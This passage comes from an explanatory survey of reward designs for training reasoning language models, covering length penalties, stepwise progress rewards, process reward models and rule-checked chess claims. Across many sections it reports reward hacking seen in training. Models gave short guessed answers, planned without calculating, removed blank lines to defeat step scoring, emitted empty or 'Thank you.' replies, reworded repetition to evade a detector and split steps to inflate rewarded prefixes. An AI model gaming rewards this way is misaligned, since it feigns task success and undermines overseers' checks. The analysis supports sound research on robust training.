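The fourth row shows a reward that compares a correct answer's length with the average for the same question. The pressure to shorten answers never stops, because some answer in the group is always the shortest and the average falls as the model writes less. Liu and colleagues found that the model hacked this reward by giving overly short answers to easy questions. Early in training, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 83.9% to 77.0% by the end. LASER, which stops rewarding further shortening once a trace is below a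 target length, kept accuracy at 83.9% with a target of 4,096 tokens.

LASER-D sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard questions and updates them during training. It classifies a question by how many of the model's attempts succeed. With eight attempts, an easy question has at least six right answers, a medium one at least three and a hard one at least one. Every 20 steps or so, the program samples answers to a few hundred training questions and chooses the smallest length *l* for which

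$$P_l \times C \geq 1$$

where $P_l$ is the share of answers with at most *l* tokens and *C* is 6, 3 or 1 for the three levels. The target for easy questions therefore has to accommodate only a sixth of the answers, and the target for medium questions a third. For hard questions it has to accommodate all of them, which leaves almost no pressure to be brief. This procedure adds 3.5% to the computation.

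Training also rewarded right answers to about 40,000 competition problems, which would probably have raised accuracy without any bonus for length, so the improvement does not show that brevity makes models more accurate. Results from larger models fit this explanation. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LASER-D rose from 73.3% to 75.4% while its traces shrank by 60%. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LASER-DE, a variant that is more lenient toward long wrong answers, fell slightly from 81.0% to 79.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model could already solve more than 76% of the training problems, so it had less to gain from them.

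### The shortest right answer so far

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, replace the chosen target with a record of what the model has already achieved. For each question, the program stores $\ell$, the length of the shortest right trace so far. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right, at most } 1.1\,\ell \text{ tokens} \\ 0.5 & \text{right, longer} \\ 0 & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

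Suppose the model first solves a question in 3,000 tokens and later in 1,200. A correct answer to that question then earns the full reward only if it is at most 1,320 tokens long, and this limit can fall but never rise.

This makes the method sensitive to lucky guesses. If the model once guesses the answer in 40 tokens, a sound derivation of 1,200 tokens gets half credit for the rest of training. Bian and colleagues report that the average record fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000 in the first 55 steps, while the average trace was still 6,300 tokens long. They interpret the gap as evidence that the model can already solve the problems much more concisely, but a record would also fall if the model just had more chances to make a lucky guess.

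Giving long right answers half credit limits the damage. If a long derivation is right 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.4, so a short guess has to be right more than 40% of the time to earn more. In general, a short answer earns more if its accuracy exceeds the long answer's accuracy multiplied by the credit for long right answers. Bian and colleagues tried four values of this credit on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used. The second column applies the rule to the 80% example.

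| Credit for long right answers | Accuracy a short answer has to exceed | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0 | 0% | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |

When long correct answers earn no credit, a short guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than a long derivation, and the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers. LASER puts less pressure on length than any of these settings, because a short answer in the same example would have to be right more than 60% of the time to earn more than the long derivation. Raising the credit from 0.5 to 0.7 added seven points on AIME, so the stronger pressure at 0.5 had made the model miss many hard problems.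 The model trained at 0.5 still scored above the untrained model.

At the default credit of 0.5, ExpThink raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 47.8% to 49.8% and cut the average trace from about 8,000 tokens to 2,900. In the same tests, a LASER model scored 49.7% with 4,700 tokens. ExpThink also raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 66.7% to 70.1% and shortened its traces by about three quarters. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with ordinary outcome training using the same amount of compute, so part of the accuracy gain may again come from the extra training.

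ExpThink also computes the advantage differently from GRPO, dividing by the number of right answers instead of the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to Bian and colleagues, training then concentrates on correctness for hard questions and on brevity for easy ones. But dividing every advantage in a group by the same number only changes how much that group counts relative to other groups, not how much length counts relative to correctness within it.

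In the experiment, the ExpThink version wrote 1,417 tokens per MATH-500 problem and the GRPO version 1,870, and the difference was larger on the other benchmarks. The published explanation does not account for this result, since ExpThink's smaller advantages would be expected to put less pressure for brevity on easy questions. For example, if all eight answers to an easy question are right and four are short, GRPO gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1, while ExpThink gives them about +0.03 and −0.03.

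### Rewards for the compression ratio

Sui, Li and Song (2026), in *Think Less, Know More*, reward the ratio between a long trace and a compressed version of it. If the original has $L$ tokens and the shorter version $L'$, a right answer after the shorter trace earns

$$R = 1 + 0.5 \times \min\left(\log\frac{L}{L'},\ 1.5\right)$$

and a wrong answer earns 0. With natural logarithms, halving the length earns a bonus of 0.35, whether the original had 800 tokens or 8,000. A fixed penalty per token would reward the second reduction ten times as much. The logarithm resembles the one in Levin's measure, where halving the running time always saves one bit. The bonus stops growing when the shorter trace is about 22% as long as the original, so there is no reward for compressing it further.

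The method, STACK, reduced the average length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces by 59.9% and raised the model's accuracy by 4.8 points across three benchmarks. But the reward is only a small part of the method, which also searches the web when the model seems uncertain, summarizes long passages and stops the reasoning when the answer has settled. STACK then pairs each original trace with its compressed version and trains the model to make the better one more probable.

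The reward adjusts how large the difference in probability should be. When Sui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without this adjustment but kept the pairs, its accuracy on AIME fell only from 57.4% to 57.1%, and its traces grew by 4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from other parts of the method.

### Rewards for information density

A short trace can still be bad, and a long one can make steady progress. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, therefore combine length with the model's uncertainty as it writes. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

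$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 3.0 when 20 tokens are equally likely. During training, the program considers only the 20 most likely tokens and averages the entropy over chunks of 50 tokens.

For each chunk, it then takes the highest entropy from that chunk to the end of the trace. If $H_1, \dots, H_T$ are the chunk entropies, the quality score is

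$$Q = 1 - \frac{1}{T \ln 20}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(H_t, \dots, H_T)$$

Taking the maximum means that uncertainty near the end also counts against the earlier chunks. Three traces with four chunks each show the effect.

| Trace | Entropy in each chunk | Highest entropy from there on | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually settles | 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Becomes uncertain at the end | 1.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 |
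| Certain throughout | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.97 |

The first two traces have nearly the same average entropy, but the second scores much lower because its uncertainty returns. The third scores highest, although its entropy never falls. The formula rewards low uncertainty, and a fall in uncertainty raises the score only because it leaves uncertainty low. A model that confidently strikes out the sixes in 16/64 can therefore score higher than one that considers two methods and rejects the wrong one.

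A trace with a wrong final answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of its quality score, so a confident error is rewarded only if the trace still reaches the right answer. The first section showed that traces with errors often do.

Wei and colleagues found some support for the score in human-labelled solutions to mathematics problems. On average, five language models were less uncertain by the end of correct solutions than by the end of incorrect ones. But the solutions came from people or other models, and the pattern was weaker for two Qwen3 models on some datasets.

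A fall in entropy was almost useless for identifying individual mistaken steps. In pairs of one correct and one mistaken step, the correct step showed the larger fall between 49% and 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score may help identify promising traces, but it does not test whether their steps are valid.

InfoDensity then adjusts the score for length. The reward for a right answer is

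$$R = Q \times \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{L - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group. With the default λ of 0.05, a trace one standard deviation shorter than average gets about 5% more than its quality score, and one that is equally longer gets 5% less. If both have the same quality, the short kind earns more on average when it is right at least 90% as often as the long kind. With a λ of 0.5, being right 37% as often is enough. In the experiments, this stronger setting led to very short traces and an accuracy of about 37%, while three weaker settings reached 57% to 60%.

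With the default setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 36.5% to 50.8%, and its average response length fell from 11,100 tokens to 7,500. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from finishing within the tests' limit of 16,384 tokens. Before this training, the model scored only 6.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, and its responses averaged 14,400 tokens. It had probably reached the limit before answering most of the questions.

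The trained model solved 27.6% of the problems that the original got wrong. In almost all of these cases, the original had run out of tokens before giving an answer, while the trained model needed 2,700 tokens on average. This helps anyone who has to limit the length of answers, but it does not mean that the model learned to solve harder problems.

*Learning to Think* (2025) also combines a reward for progress with a penalty. It divides a trace into episodes, rewards each one for raising the model's chance of reaching the right answer, and subtracts an estimate of how much information the episode would add to the model's parameters. The penalty doesn't count tokens, so it discourages length only indirectly, by giving episodes that bring little progress a negative net reward.

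A confident error that leads away from the right answer does worse under this reward than under InfoDensity's quality score, because it lowers the chance of success. But an invalid step that happens to lead toward the right answer still earns a reward.

### When shortening removes waste

Text that follows a settled answer is often unnecessary. STACK detects this point by prompting the model for a final answer after each reasoning step and comparing its probabilities for the possible answers with those from the previous step. If they are nearly the same, the reasoning stops. With this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% on AIME with 7,274 tokens per problem, compared with 53.8% and 13,178 tokens before training. When Sui and colleagues instead encouraged the model to write the marker that ends its reasoning, accuracy fell to 31.7%, even though the traces were longer than under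 the first rule, at 10,693 tokens. Accuracy was lower because the second rule sometimes stopped the model before it had found an answer.

Much of the text that length rewards remove is hesitation. In Bian and colleagues' model, words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" became 78.8% less frequent and the number of reasoning steps fell from 218 to 81, while average accuracy rose by two points. Traces shrank by 79.8% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and by 65.4% on the hardest, where problems need more working. Shorter traces also allowed more attempts within the same token limit. With 200,000 tokens per AIME problem and a majority vote over the answers, the ExpThink model scored 12.2 points higher than the original model.

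Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini label the kinds of reasoning in their model's traces. As LASER-DE shortened the traces, the share of backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%, while the shares of checking, listing cases and setting subgoals held steady. They conclude that the model kept its core reasoning. But these are shares of a much smaller total, so the model probably also did less checking per problem. Because the model can't predict which checks it will need, it has to do some that look unnecessary afterwards.

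### When it removes needed steps

A strict length limit hurts accuracy on hard problems first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a limit of 4,096 tokens lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH500 and from 28.9% to 19.2% on AIME, a loss of a third of the correct AIME answers. Before training, more than 75% of AIME traces exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of MATH500 traces. A limit that mainly removes repetition on one benchmark can therefore cut off most attempts on another.

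Traces that are already short contain little to remove. The Llama model that lost a third of its right answers started with 78 tokens per problem, barely enough for a few lines of arithmetic. The models that shortened their traces without losing accuracy usually started with thousands of tokens per problem.

Xie and colleagues studied which parts of such short traces a model can do without. Their method replaces groups of two to five tokens with a single vector each. Compressing random groups lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard from 54.7% to 17.3%, while leaving the numbers as text and compressing only what lay between them lowered it to 51.8%. This suggests that the model needs exact numbers in writing more than it needs phrases such as "so she has". However, some of the difference comes from compressing less, because the second version kept about 80% of the original length on GSM-Hard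 and the first kept roughly 30%.

A fairer test used another of their models, which chooses at every point how many tokens to compress. The table shows its results on grade-school problems with no compression, with groups of random size, and with group sizes chosen by a small trained network called the gate.

| What the model compresses | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.7% | 23.8 |
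| Random groups | 35.2% | 14.3 |
| Groups chosen by the gate | 50.6% | 11.9 |

The researchers trained the gate by comparing how well the model could predict the rest of a correct solution after each choice. The gate produced shorter traces than random choice and lost far fewer correct answers, so it matters which parts of a trace are removed as well as how many.

With their main method, which also uses vectors, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 54.1% on four arithmetic benchmarks and wrote 25.9 tokens per problem, compared with 56.9% and 62.1 tokens for the same model with ordinary written reasoning. The reward was 1 minus 0.01 per token for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The penalty per token was twice that of the run that failed, but the model could move part of its reasoning into vectors instead of leaving it out. As with LiteReason, a person can read only the part that is still in words.

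## Rewards for the progress each step makes

A length penalty penalizes a step that solves the problem as much as an equally long step that repeats the question. Several methods instead reward each step for raising the chance that the model will finish correctly. *Learning to Think*, covered in the previous section, rewards long episodes of a trace this way, while the methods in this section reward single steps.

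Let $V_k$ be the probability that the policy reaches the right answer after it has written *k* steps. The progress of step *k* is

$$r_k = V_k - V_{k-1}$$

Suppose a model has to work out the price of an $80 coat after a 25% discount and then a 10% tax. The right answer is $66. The model starts with a 50% chance of getting this right and writes four steps.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
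|---|---|---|
| "Find the sale price, then add the tax." | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| "The sale price is 80 − 20 = 60." | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| "The tax is 10% of 60, which is 10." | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| "The final price is 60 + 10 = 70." | 0 | −0.1 |

An outcome reward gives all four steps the same negative credit. The progress column shows that the first two steps helped and the third led away from the correct answer.

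### Three ways to estimate the chance of success

The most direct method is to stop after a step, let the model finish the solution many times and count the right answers. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) estimated the quality of steps this way and used the results to train a reward model without human labels. The method takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 20 steps with 32 completions per step needs 640 extra completions. Using fewer makes the estimate noisy. If the true chance of a right answer is 0.5, the typical error with eight completions is about 0.18, which is larger than the progress many useful steps make.

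A cheaper method is to read the model's own probability of the reference answer after each step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call the resulting reward marginal information gain. After step *k* they compute

$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{L}\log p(a^* \mid q, z_{\le k})$$

where $z_{\le k}$ is the trace up to that step and *L* is the number of tokens in the reference answer. This is the average log-probability reward from the section on reference answers, measured after every step instead of once at the end. It added only 7% to the training time of a 3-billion-parameter model.

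To test whether $\ell_k$ tracks the chance of success, Wang's team took 225 unfinished solutions to grade-school problems and completed each one 32 times. The rank correlation between $\ell_k$ and the share of completions with the right answer was 0.62. For the step's position in the trace, a much cruder guide, the correlation was 0.25. $\ell_k$ is therefore a useful indicator of the chance of success, at least on easy problems with short answers.

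The third method uses a process reward model to score each step. Once trained, the model needs neither extra completions nor a reference answer. The score's meaning depends on the training labels. Labels from completions, as in Math-Shepherd, measure how useful a step is to the policy, so a model trained on them learns to estimate the chance of success. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset from 2023, people instead marked whether each step was correct, which is closer to validity. A model trained on these labels may give a high score to a step that restates the question, because the step is correct even though it makes no progress.

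### Why loops earn nothing

The differences in the coat example add up to −0.5, which is the final chance of success minus the initial one. This always happens, because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_k - V_{k-1}\right) = V_K - V_0$$

If the model writes that its correct sale price may be wrong, the chance of success might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and then return to 0.9 when the model confirms the price. The rewards for these two steps are −0.3 and +0.3, so repeating them adds nothing to the total. Splitting one step into five doesn't increase the total either, because the five smaller rewards add up to the original one.

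The equation also implies that exact progress rewards rank whole traces for a question just as the outcome reward does, and only change which steps get the credit. Every trace for a question starts from the same $V_0$ and ends at 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. For the coat problem, a right trace therefore earns 0.5 in total and a wrong one −0.5, the same gap of 1 as under an outcome reward.

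Reinforcement learning researchers have known a general form of this result since 1999. Adding differences of this kind to an existing reward is called potential-based shaping. It leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the estimates are poor, as long as every finished attempt ends at the same estimated value.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, apply it to a process reward model. Their model estimates $h_k$, the probability that step *k* is the one that puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the trace is still sound after *k* steps is then a product, and the reward is the change in its logarithm:

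$$S_k = \prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-h_j), \qquad r_k = \log S_k - \log S_{k-1} = \log(1-h_k)$$

No step can earn more than 0, so extra steps can't raise the total. When the model guided a search over 100 candidate solutions, accuracy on MATH500 was 64.1%, versus 60.1% with an ordinary process reward model. Zhang and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning with this reward resisted reward hacking and matched training on known answers.

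The 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee that result, because it covers progress rewards added to a real outcome reward, and here the total is only the reward model's own estimate of final success. An empty trace has no steps that could go wrong, so the formula would give it the maximum reward of 0. Whether the policy can exploit this depends on how the reward model scores an unfinished answer.

### Paying only for new highs

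Wang and colleagues do not use plain differences. Their program remembers the highest value of $\ell$ so far and pays a step only for exceeding it:

$$g_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\right)$$

The total reward is now the highest value minus the initial one. With the probabilities in the coat example, the rule gives the first two steps 0.1 and 0.3, and the last two nothing. The trace receives 0.4 in total although its answer is wrong. Plain differences would have given it −0.5.

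The rule rewards only rises above the previous record because it never subtracts reward for a fall. If it rewarded every rise and ignored every fall, the model could gain 0.3 each time it raised a doubt about its sale price and then resolved it. In a comparison on 84 traces, rewarding every rise gave a rank correlation of 0.41 with estimated success, while rewarding only new highs gave 0.67. Simply subtracting the initial value from the final one also gave 0.67, so rewarding new highs was no better than this simpler rule.

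Rewarding each new high in the model's probability for the right answer also creates a loophole. If the right answer is 66, an unsure model could write "perhaps it is 64", then "perhaps it is 66", then "perhaps it is 70". The probability would peak at 66, and the trace would keep that reward whatever came next. Wang's team reports no such case, and their method includes a separate reward for a correct final answer. They do point out that longer traces have more chances to reach a new high through noise alone, and that an invalid step earns credit if it makes the reference answer more likely.

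Despite its name, the method gives all the reasoning tokens in a trace the same advantage rather than crediting each step separately. It calculates this advantage by adding up the trace's new highs and comparing the total with those of the other traces for the question. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 64.9% on four text benchmarks with the shared advantage and 64.4% with a matching variant that divided the reward among the steps. These were single runs, so the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that dividing the reward helped.

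The full method, which also trains the model to imitate its own correct traces, averaged 65.1%, compared with 63.9% for an outcome reward. A reward for new highs, combined only with a format reward, reached 63.0%. At 7 billion parameters, the full method scored 73.5% and the outcome reward 70.8%. The full method's process term had a hundredth of the weight of its outcome term, so the process term probably mattered most when the answers to a question were all right or all wrong, because the outcome term was then zero.

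### Sums and minimums of step scores

Scores for single steps don't cancel when they are summed, because they aren't differences between two values. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding them up is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models.

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, because an early step can make later ones possible. The table applies this to the coat example, with scores that a process reward model might give. The last column shows PURE, the alternative that Cheng's team proposes.

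| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Sale price | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Wrong tax | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Final price | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the sum, training makes the plan more likely and everything after it less likely. If the model adds a second planning sentence that also scores 0.9, the first one's credit rises from 0.7 to 1.6, even though the model is no closer to a solution. Dropping the calculation would also raise the total, from 0.7 to 0.9.

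When credit is based on the minimum step score, the lowest-scoring step determines the credit for itself and every step before it, and later steps get none. Adding a step, such as another planning sentence, can never raise the minimum. The credit also stays within the range of a single score, whereas a sum can grow with the number of steps.

Cheng and colleagues took the idea from a common way of choosing among finished solutions, which ranks each solution by its worst step. To avoid rewriting the training program, they keep the sum but first reweight the scores:

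$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

The lowest score gets the largest weight, and as *T* approaches 0, the sum of the reweighted scores approaches the minimum. They used a *T* of 0.1.

One of their training examples shows the same pattern as the coat problem. The model had to rotate a complex number. It wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, and made its first error in the second solution step. The sum gave the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave every solution step a negative credit. The reweighted version gave all nine steps a negative credit, with the most negative at the first error.

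However, the minimum still rewards stopping early. If the model wrote only the plan for the coat problem, its worst score would be +0.9 instead of −0.7. Its true chance of success would be 0, so exact progress rewards would give that trace −0.5.

### Three ways to game a process reward model

Cheng's team trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. The process reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on PRM800K. It averaged 57.5 out of 100 on a benchmark that tests whether such models can find the first error in a solution. This was slightly above the best earlier result in the comparison, but the model was still unreliable at finding errors.

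With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed by step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The researchers observed three kinds of reward hacking across their experiments.

The first was to think without solving. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, the model wrote seven steps with headings, each naming a sensible technique, such as simplifying the expression or exploring relationships between the angles. The last step was to add up the results, but the model never calculated a number. As in the coat example, summing the step rewards had rewarded planning more than calculation.

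The second was to write the whole solution as one step, and it was caused by the baseline for the advantages. In one version, the program calculated the average score per step in the other traces and subtracted it once for every remaining step, so dividing an equally good solution into more steps could turn its advantage from positive to negative. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two traces each have a total reward of 0.6. A trace with ten steps gets an advantage of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and a trace with one step gets 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5.

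The program recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. In one example, it had to find the median of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It placed the corners so that one of the equal sides had length 32, and got √545 instead of 30. A step-by-step judge should catch this error, but without blank lines it could give only one score to the entire solution. Cheng's team fixed the baseline by averaging over token positions up to the maximum length instead of over steps.

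(If the average score were negative, the same baseline would favor more steps instead of fewer, so the direction of the bias depends on how well the model is doing.)

The third hack was to write nothing of substance. The model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the response empty. The process reward model gave these harmless openings high scores because its input is only the question and the text so far, which doesn't show that nothing will follow. The minimum rule can't prevent this, because a trace with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. This hack appeared in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. In the main run it began at step 270, when the reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply.

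### A few known answers

An outcome reward directly discourages the third hack, because an empty response never matches a reference answer. Cheng and colleagues supplied reference answers for a random tenth of the problems, about 800, and kept the process rewards for every problem. Training then stayed as stable as in the outcome-only runs, which had reference answers for all the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in percent.

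| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward | Process reward, minimum | Process reward and 10% known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combined method did best with every model, but its headline average of 53.3% depends heavily on one small test. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, it scored 82.5% and the outcome reward scored 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. Without AMC23, that model averages 46.0% with the combined method and 45.3% with the outcome reward. The lead for Qwen2.5-7B is spread more evenly across the tests.

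Methods that used process rewards also learned faster, reaching the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that the outcome reward needed. But the results for process rewards alone depend more on known answers than they seem to, because Cheng's team reports the best saved version of each model. Without benchmark scores, it would be hard to know which version came before the hacking.

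Checking answers against known ones did not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began at step 361 to write long, highly repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. The verifier accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then tried withholding the reward when a program detected repetition, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program did not detect. Their process reward model did not penalize the repetition either, because its training data contained no examples of endless repetition.

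### DeepSeek's decision and a method without a judge

DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it described R1, as Cheng and colleagues note. According to Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, DeepSeek gave two reasons, that such models are difficult to train and that their scores can't be guaranteed to be reliable. A third reason, described in the first section, is that they are susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. PURE's results with process rewards alone support this third reason, and its fix still needed some known answers.

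All three objections concern a learned judge, and Yue's method, VSRM, measures progress without one. A program divides the trace at words such as "however", "so" and "wait", which often mark the start of a new step. After each step, it inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, has the model answer several times and checks the answers. A step's reward is the change in the share of correct answers since the previous step.

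This measures something slightly different from Math-Shepherd's completions. The model has to answer at once, so the result shows how ready it is to answer, not how likely it is to succeed if it continues. A useful preparatory step may leave that share unchanged. Yue's team found that most differences were zero, so they added a rule that looks ahead. If a step changes nothing, it receives a discounted part of the next clear change:

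$$r_i = \gamma^q\, d_{i+q}$$

where $d_{i+q}$ is the change in accuracy *q* steps later and γ is less than 1.

The rewards then no longer add up to the final value minus the initial value. With a γ of 0.8, a gain of 0.5 after three flat steps yields a total reward of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.32 + 0.26 = 1.48, so a model could increase its reward by inserting idle steps before a gain. A minimum distance between cuts and a limit on how far the program looks ahead make this harder. The results below, for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from the previous section, show no sign of it.

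| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 12,605 | 82.4% | 4,960 |
| Outcome reward | 29.0% | 11,111 | 82.3% | 3,968 |
| Progress added, no looking ahead | 28.8% | 8,638 | 81.1% | 2,990 |
| Progress added, looking ahead | 29.2% | 7,065 | 82.2% | 2,400 |

Accuracy barely changed, but the traces became much shorter even though the reward doesn't penalize token use. This is probably because once all the sampled answers are right, further steps can lower the reward but not raise it, which favors stopping. DeepSeek-R1, acting as a judge, found ineffective steps in 312 of 500 responses before training and 126 afterwards. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.1% to 51.8%.

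### Keeping the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a process reward model, but only on traces with a wrong final answer, and only to find the first incorrect step. The steps before it are called the good prefix. In 3,000 wrong traces, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the good prefix made up 34% of the steps.

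VPPO first gives every token of a correct trace a value of 1. In a wrong trace, it gives the tokens of the good prefix 0.5 and the rest 0. It then subtracts the group's average from each value. Suppose one of four traces is correct and each of the others has a good prefix that covers half its tokens. The average is 0.44, so the tokens of the correct trace get an advantage of +0.56, those of the good prefixes +0.06 and the rest −0.44. If all four traces are wrong, the good prefixes get +0.25 and the rest −0.25, whereas an outcome reward would provide no training signal.

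When most traces in a group are right, the average can exceed 0.5, and then even a good prefix gets a negative advantage. For Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to follow instructions, Liu's team found that raising these negative advantages to zero worked better.

With the first version of VPPO, the model again gamed the step count. The program recognised steps by the label "Step" and a number, so the model could split a long faulty step into many short ones and move most of its text ahead of the first error, into the rewarded prefix. The number of steps rose substantially during training. Liu and colleagues responded by leaving the end of the prefix unrewarded, for as many tokens as the question contained, so that small steps just before the error earned nothing. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy, though they acknowledge that they chose the cutoff by trial and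 that it may not suit other settings.

The table compares average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. "Mixed scores" is an earlier method that adds the average step score to the outcome reward.

| Model | Outcome reward | Mixed scores | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Adding step scores to the reward made all three models worse than leaving the scores out, while using a process reward model's scores only to locate errors improved all three. The gains are modest, and about two thirds of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain comes from one competition, HMMT 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. Each training step took about 1.1 times as long with VPPO as with the outcome reward.

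Liu's team also presents evidence that good prefixes are worth saving. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached a correct answer when it continued from one of its own good prefixes. This comparison gives the prefixes an advantage because the model continued 32 times from each one, which allowed up to 1,024 new tries on a problem after 32 failed attempts.

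VPPO rewards steps for being free of detected errors, whether or not they make progress. A trace that restates the question at length before going wrong can therefore receive as much reward as one that was a line away from the answer when it went wrong. VPPO's reward tracks validity more closely than VSRM's does, but it depends on the judge's ability to spot the first mistake.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) deals with groups that have no right answer by adding a correct derivation to every group, so there is always at least one trace to learn from. The paper uses logic and algebra problems in which a model must either derive the answer or recognise that the premises do not determine it. On the algebra problems that did have an answer, three small models scored close to zero once the derivation was longer than six steps, and training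 with outcome rewards struggled because early attempts were so often all wrong. The method assigns no credit to single steps, but it needs a complete reference solution for every problem. The researchers could generate these automatically because they had constructed the problems themselves.

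## Intermediate claims checked by rules and proof assistants

Most of the process rewards in the previous section relied on a learned model to judge free text, and the policies learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Some claims can be checked without a learned judge, such as whether a chess move captures a pawn, which follows from the rules, or whether 6 × 2 is 12, which a calculator can confirm. Such claims are hard to find in ordinary prose because a model can word each of them in many ways. Developers can teach the model to write in a fixed format, so that a simple program can pick out the claims, or have it write in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step.

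### A fixed format for chess analysis

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a fixed format in a method they call verifiable process supervision (VPS). They tested it mainly on chess puzzles, in which a model must find the best move.

They first generated 10,000 example traces from positions that Stockfish, a strong chess program, had analyzed. Each trace lists, for three candidate moves, what the move captures, whether it gives check or forces checkmate, how the game is likely to continue, how large the advantage is in pawns, and how likely the player is to win. The trace then ends with the best move. By imitating these examples, the model learned to put every claim in a predictable place.

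During reinforcement learning, a program extracts the claims by matching patterns in the text and compares them with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's analysis. Each type of claim gets a score between 0 and 1. A claim about check is either right or wrong, but a claim about a number can earn partial credit. If the claimed win rate differs from Stockfish's by *d* percentage points, the score is

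$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & d \leq 0.1 \\ 1 - \dfrac{d - 0.1}{9.9} & 0.1 < d \leq 10 \\ 0 & d > 10 \end{cases}$$

A claim of 82% when Stockfish gives 87% therefore earns 0.51, and a missing claim earns 0. A consistency score also tests whether the model chose the move with the highest win rate in its own analysis.

The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $R_{\text{move}}$ is a small chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, $r_k$ is the score for claim type *k*, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1.

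Once every trace gets a claim type right, its score no longer affects the advantages, so any weight on it is wasted. Kim and colleagues therefore keep a running average $\mu_k$ of each score and shift the weight toward the types with low averages:

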